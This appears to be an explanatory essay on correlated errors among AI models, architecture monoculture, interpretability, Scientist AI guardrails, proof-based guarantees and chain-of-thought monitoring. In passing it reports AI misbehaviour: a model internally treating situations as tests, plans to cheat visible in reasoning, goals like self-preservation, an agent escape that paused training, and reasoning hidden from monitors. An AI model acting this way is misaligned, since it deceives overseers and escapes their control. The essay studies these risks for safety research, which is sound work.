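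Such tests normally need an answer key, which a developer doesn't have for a deployed agent. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute. They gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error, and nobody has to look up the answer. On three of the test sets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check can't detect errors when two models consistently give the same wrong answer, which is how a well-trained monitor would usually fail.

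### How much of the similarity comes from architecture

In Kim and colleagues' data from Hugging Face, two models with the same architecture label agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than two with different labels, after adjusting for other features. Two models from the same company agreed about 7 points more often than two from different companies. But pairs of average accuracy that shared neither architecture label nor company still agreed about 40% of the time, compared with 13% expected from guessing. So most of the agreement beyond chance must have other causes, or come from something nearly all the models have in common.

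The models share the transformer architecture, and the leaderboard's labels mostly distinguish one developer's version of it from another's. Comparing labels therefore can't show what the transformer itself contributes. The comparison may also overstate the effect of the smaller differences between versions, because two models with the same label often share training data or even starting weights.

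Goel and colleagues looked at Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. They concluded that using this design may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. Their analysis was preliminary, but it is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that data and training matter more than architecture.

There are good reasons to expect different companies' models to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines the use of AI to write and test software, points out that companies train on overlapping public text, build on the same base models and use the same tests to measure progress. Undisclosed connections between models may be common too. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions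 both got wrong.

Later training may also make models more similar. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes similarity between models to training on judgements of which answer is better. It found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that a simulated market of ten did no better than one copy.

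Models from the same family do not always make more similar errors than models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme cases, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest.

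A better test would be to train two architectures on identical data, and one architecture on two different datasets, then compare the models' mistakes question by question. MiniMax has already trained matched models with full and sparse attention to compare their scores, so checking which questions each got wrong would take little extra work. Until someone does this, developers have little reason to expect that replacing full attention would stop their models from making the same mistakes. Varying the training data would be more promising to start with, although companies that all want the best available text will tend to collect the same text.

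### What safety researchers can reuse

The benefit of similarity is easiest to see in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

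The method worked on three Claude models of different sizes and ages. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, even though it hadn't written that it was. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods. They also released versions for popular open models. The method carries over to other models, but researchers have to train a new pair for each one.

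A simpler tool, Anthropic's Jacobian lens, has also spread to another developer's model. It shows which concepts a model represents in its middle layers, before it produces an answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy readings and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They published the code and a demonstration on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so anyone studying that model can use a technique that Anthropic developed for its own.

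Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with interpretability tools that turn activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work. This proved difficult, and the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why models have misbehaved. But Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

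None of these safety methods seems to require full attention. Interpretability tools read the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and hybrid models pass on the same kind of numbers. The tools would need more work for a system with a very different design. Behavioural tests depend even less on architecture, because a tester who asks a model to help with a cyberattack needs only its replies. So the safety benefit of similarity comes mainly from the shared recipe and the shared use of text for answers, and developers can vary the type of attention without losing much of that benefit.

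Reading two models' activations doesn't make their errors independent. Gorbett and colleagues' probes had less false agreement than the models' written answers (9.1% against 13.3%), but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. Similarity between models also helps attackers, since a method that misleads one model may work on others.

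Suppose the three models in the example share a single design, and researchers who concentrate on it reduce each model's error rate from 10% to 4%, but the models now always fail together. All three fail in 4% of cases, and none fails in the rest. If researchers had to divide their time among three designs, the error rate might stay at 10%, with independent errors. At least one model would then fail in 27% of cases, but all three would fail in only 0.1%. The single design is much safer if one failure is enough to cause a disaster, but much more dangerous if people rely on the models to catch each other's mistakes.

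A developer can get some of both benefits by using the best-understood design for its agents and choosing a monitor whose errors overlap as little as possible with the agents' errors. It would have to measure that overlap at the start and again whenever either model changed.

Safety researchers can converge too. A year before Lindsey's update, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had also turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving practical problems. Both teams may have drawn the right conclusion from their own results. But if they gave up on complete explanations too early, few other groups have the staff and models to continue the work.

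In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata thinks the outlook for explaining how networks work is much better than researchers feared. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, most of the last layer's units each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units when they run short of space, but Cammarata blames faults in InceptionV1's architecture. After ordinary improvements that engineers had made for other reasons, with the network's size and training data unchanged, between 99% and 100% of the last layer's units became easy to interpret.

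If this holds for language models, architecture affects safety by making a model easier or harder to inspect, and developers who share an easily inspected design would all benefit. Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire and so has an interest in the answer, calls the idea a working hypothesis. Finding easily interpreted units in an image network also falls far short of explaining why an agent broke into a computer.

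### Scientist AI and designs with guarantees

Some researchers want to make AI safe by changing what kind of system it is. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. They think the main danger comes from agents, which plan and act to achieve goals, because current training methods may give them goals that nobody chose, such as self-preservation. One part of the Scientist AI would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities to show how uncertain the answers are.

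Bengio and colleagues would use the Scientist AI for scientific research, including research on AI safety, and as a guardrail on agents that other people build. Suppose an agent running a company's computers tries to delete old records. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the deletion would cause serious harm, and ordinary software would block it if the estimate were above, say, one in a thousand.

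The Scientist AI proposal concerns what a system learns to do more than how its layers work, so a developer could build a Scientist AI with transformers. Switching to another architecture would not by itself stop a developer from building a dangerous agent.

It would also be easy to turn a good predictor into an agent. A program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, and repeat. The predictor would have no goals of its own, but the two together would behave as if they had one. The predictor's safety therefore depends on who can use it and for what.

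As a guardrail, it would have to predict the effects of plans made by agents that might be more capable than it is. It would also learn about the world from much the same text as those agents. If both learned the same error from that text, the guardrail would approve actions it should block. Training it for a different purpose might make its errors less like an agent's, but the evidence from other models is a reason to test whether it does before relying on the guardrail.

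Competition is a further obstacle, because customers pay for agents that complete tasks, and a developer that offered only predictions would lose that income to its rivals. The guardrail is easier to sell because it adds to an agent without replacing it.

Another approach is to build systems that come with a mathematical guarantee. People would write down precisely what the system must never do and build a model of its surroundings. The system could then take an action only with a proof that the action follows the rules according to this model. A simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it. Such proofs used to take experts a great deal of time, but the computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 make the idea much more practical.

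The weak point of a safety proof is the rules it relies on. A programmer can state exactly what it means for a program never to open a file outside one folder, but nobody can state as exactly what it means never to help with fraud. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* raises a similar problem for software testing, where any number of models may check a program against a specification that none of them wrote or can question. A proof also covers only the dangers included in its model of the AI's surroundings, so it would not help if that model left out a faulty chip or an employee whom the AI could deceive.

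Guarantees are therefore more useful for parts of a system than for a general assistant. For example, a proof that an internet filter lets through only approved traffic might have prevented the escape that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026. Such a proof would be valuable whatever the agent's architecture, so developers could start with proofs of this kind without waiting for a new kind of AI.

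### Reasoning in readable text

Today's language models have a safety advantage that some new designs would remove. When a model works on a hard problem, it usually writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. A person or another model can read these steps and may find a plan to cheat before the first model carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new but fragile opportunity for safety and acknowledges that some misbehaviour would still escape notice.

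The advantage comes partly from the architecture. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Kimi K3 has 93, so if each layer did one step of a calculation, 930 steps that each depend on the one before would take at least ten tokens. The model would have to write something down and continue from there. An architecture that could send its activations through the same layers many times before writing anything could do all 930 steps without producing any visible text along the way.

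A model that reasons in internal numbers instead of written words might well be cheaper or more capable, because those numbers can carry more information than a word. It could still be a transformer in most other respects, so a count of architectures might record it as a small variation. But the change would remove one of the few ways people have to follow what a model is doing.

Even now, a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, and the model can do simpler calculations without writing them down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that allow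 AI systems to be monitored are weakening. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its full designs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change comes from architecture and how much from training or greater ability.

Tools that read activations could recover some of the information that monitors lose, which is one reason Anthropic's team has changed its priorities. But anyone who can see a model's full output can read its written reasoning, while reading activations requires access to the model itself and a tool trained for it. With these tools, a regulator or customer would depend much more on the developer.

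Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring, and Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI should not be made more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. A developer in a race has a reason to accept weaker oversight. If hidden reasoning made its models a fifth cheaper to run, it would keep the whole saving, while everyone else would share the loss of oversight. Its rivals would then have to adopt the same design or charge more for models that people can still check.
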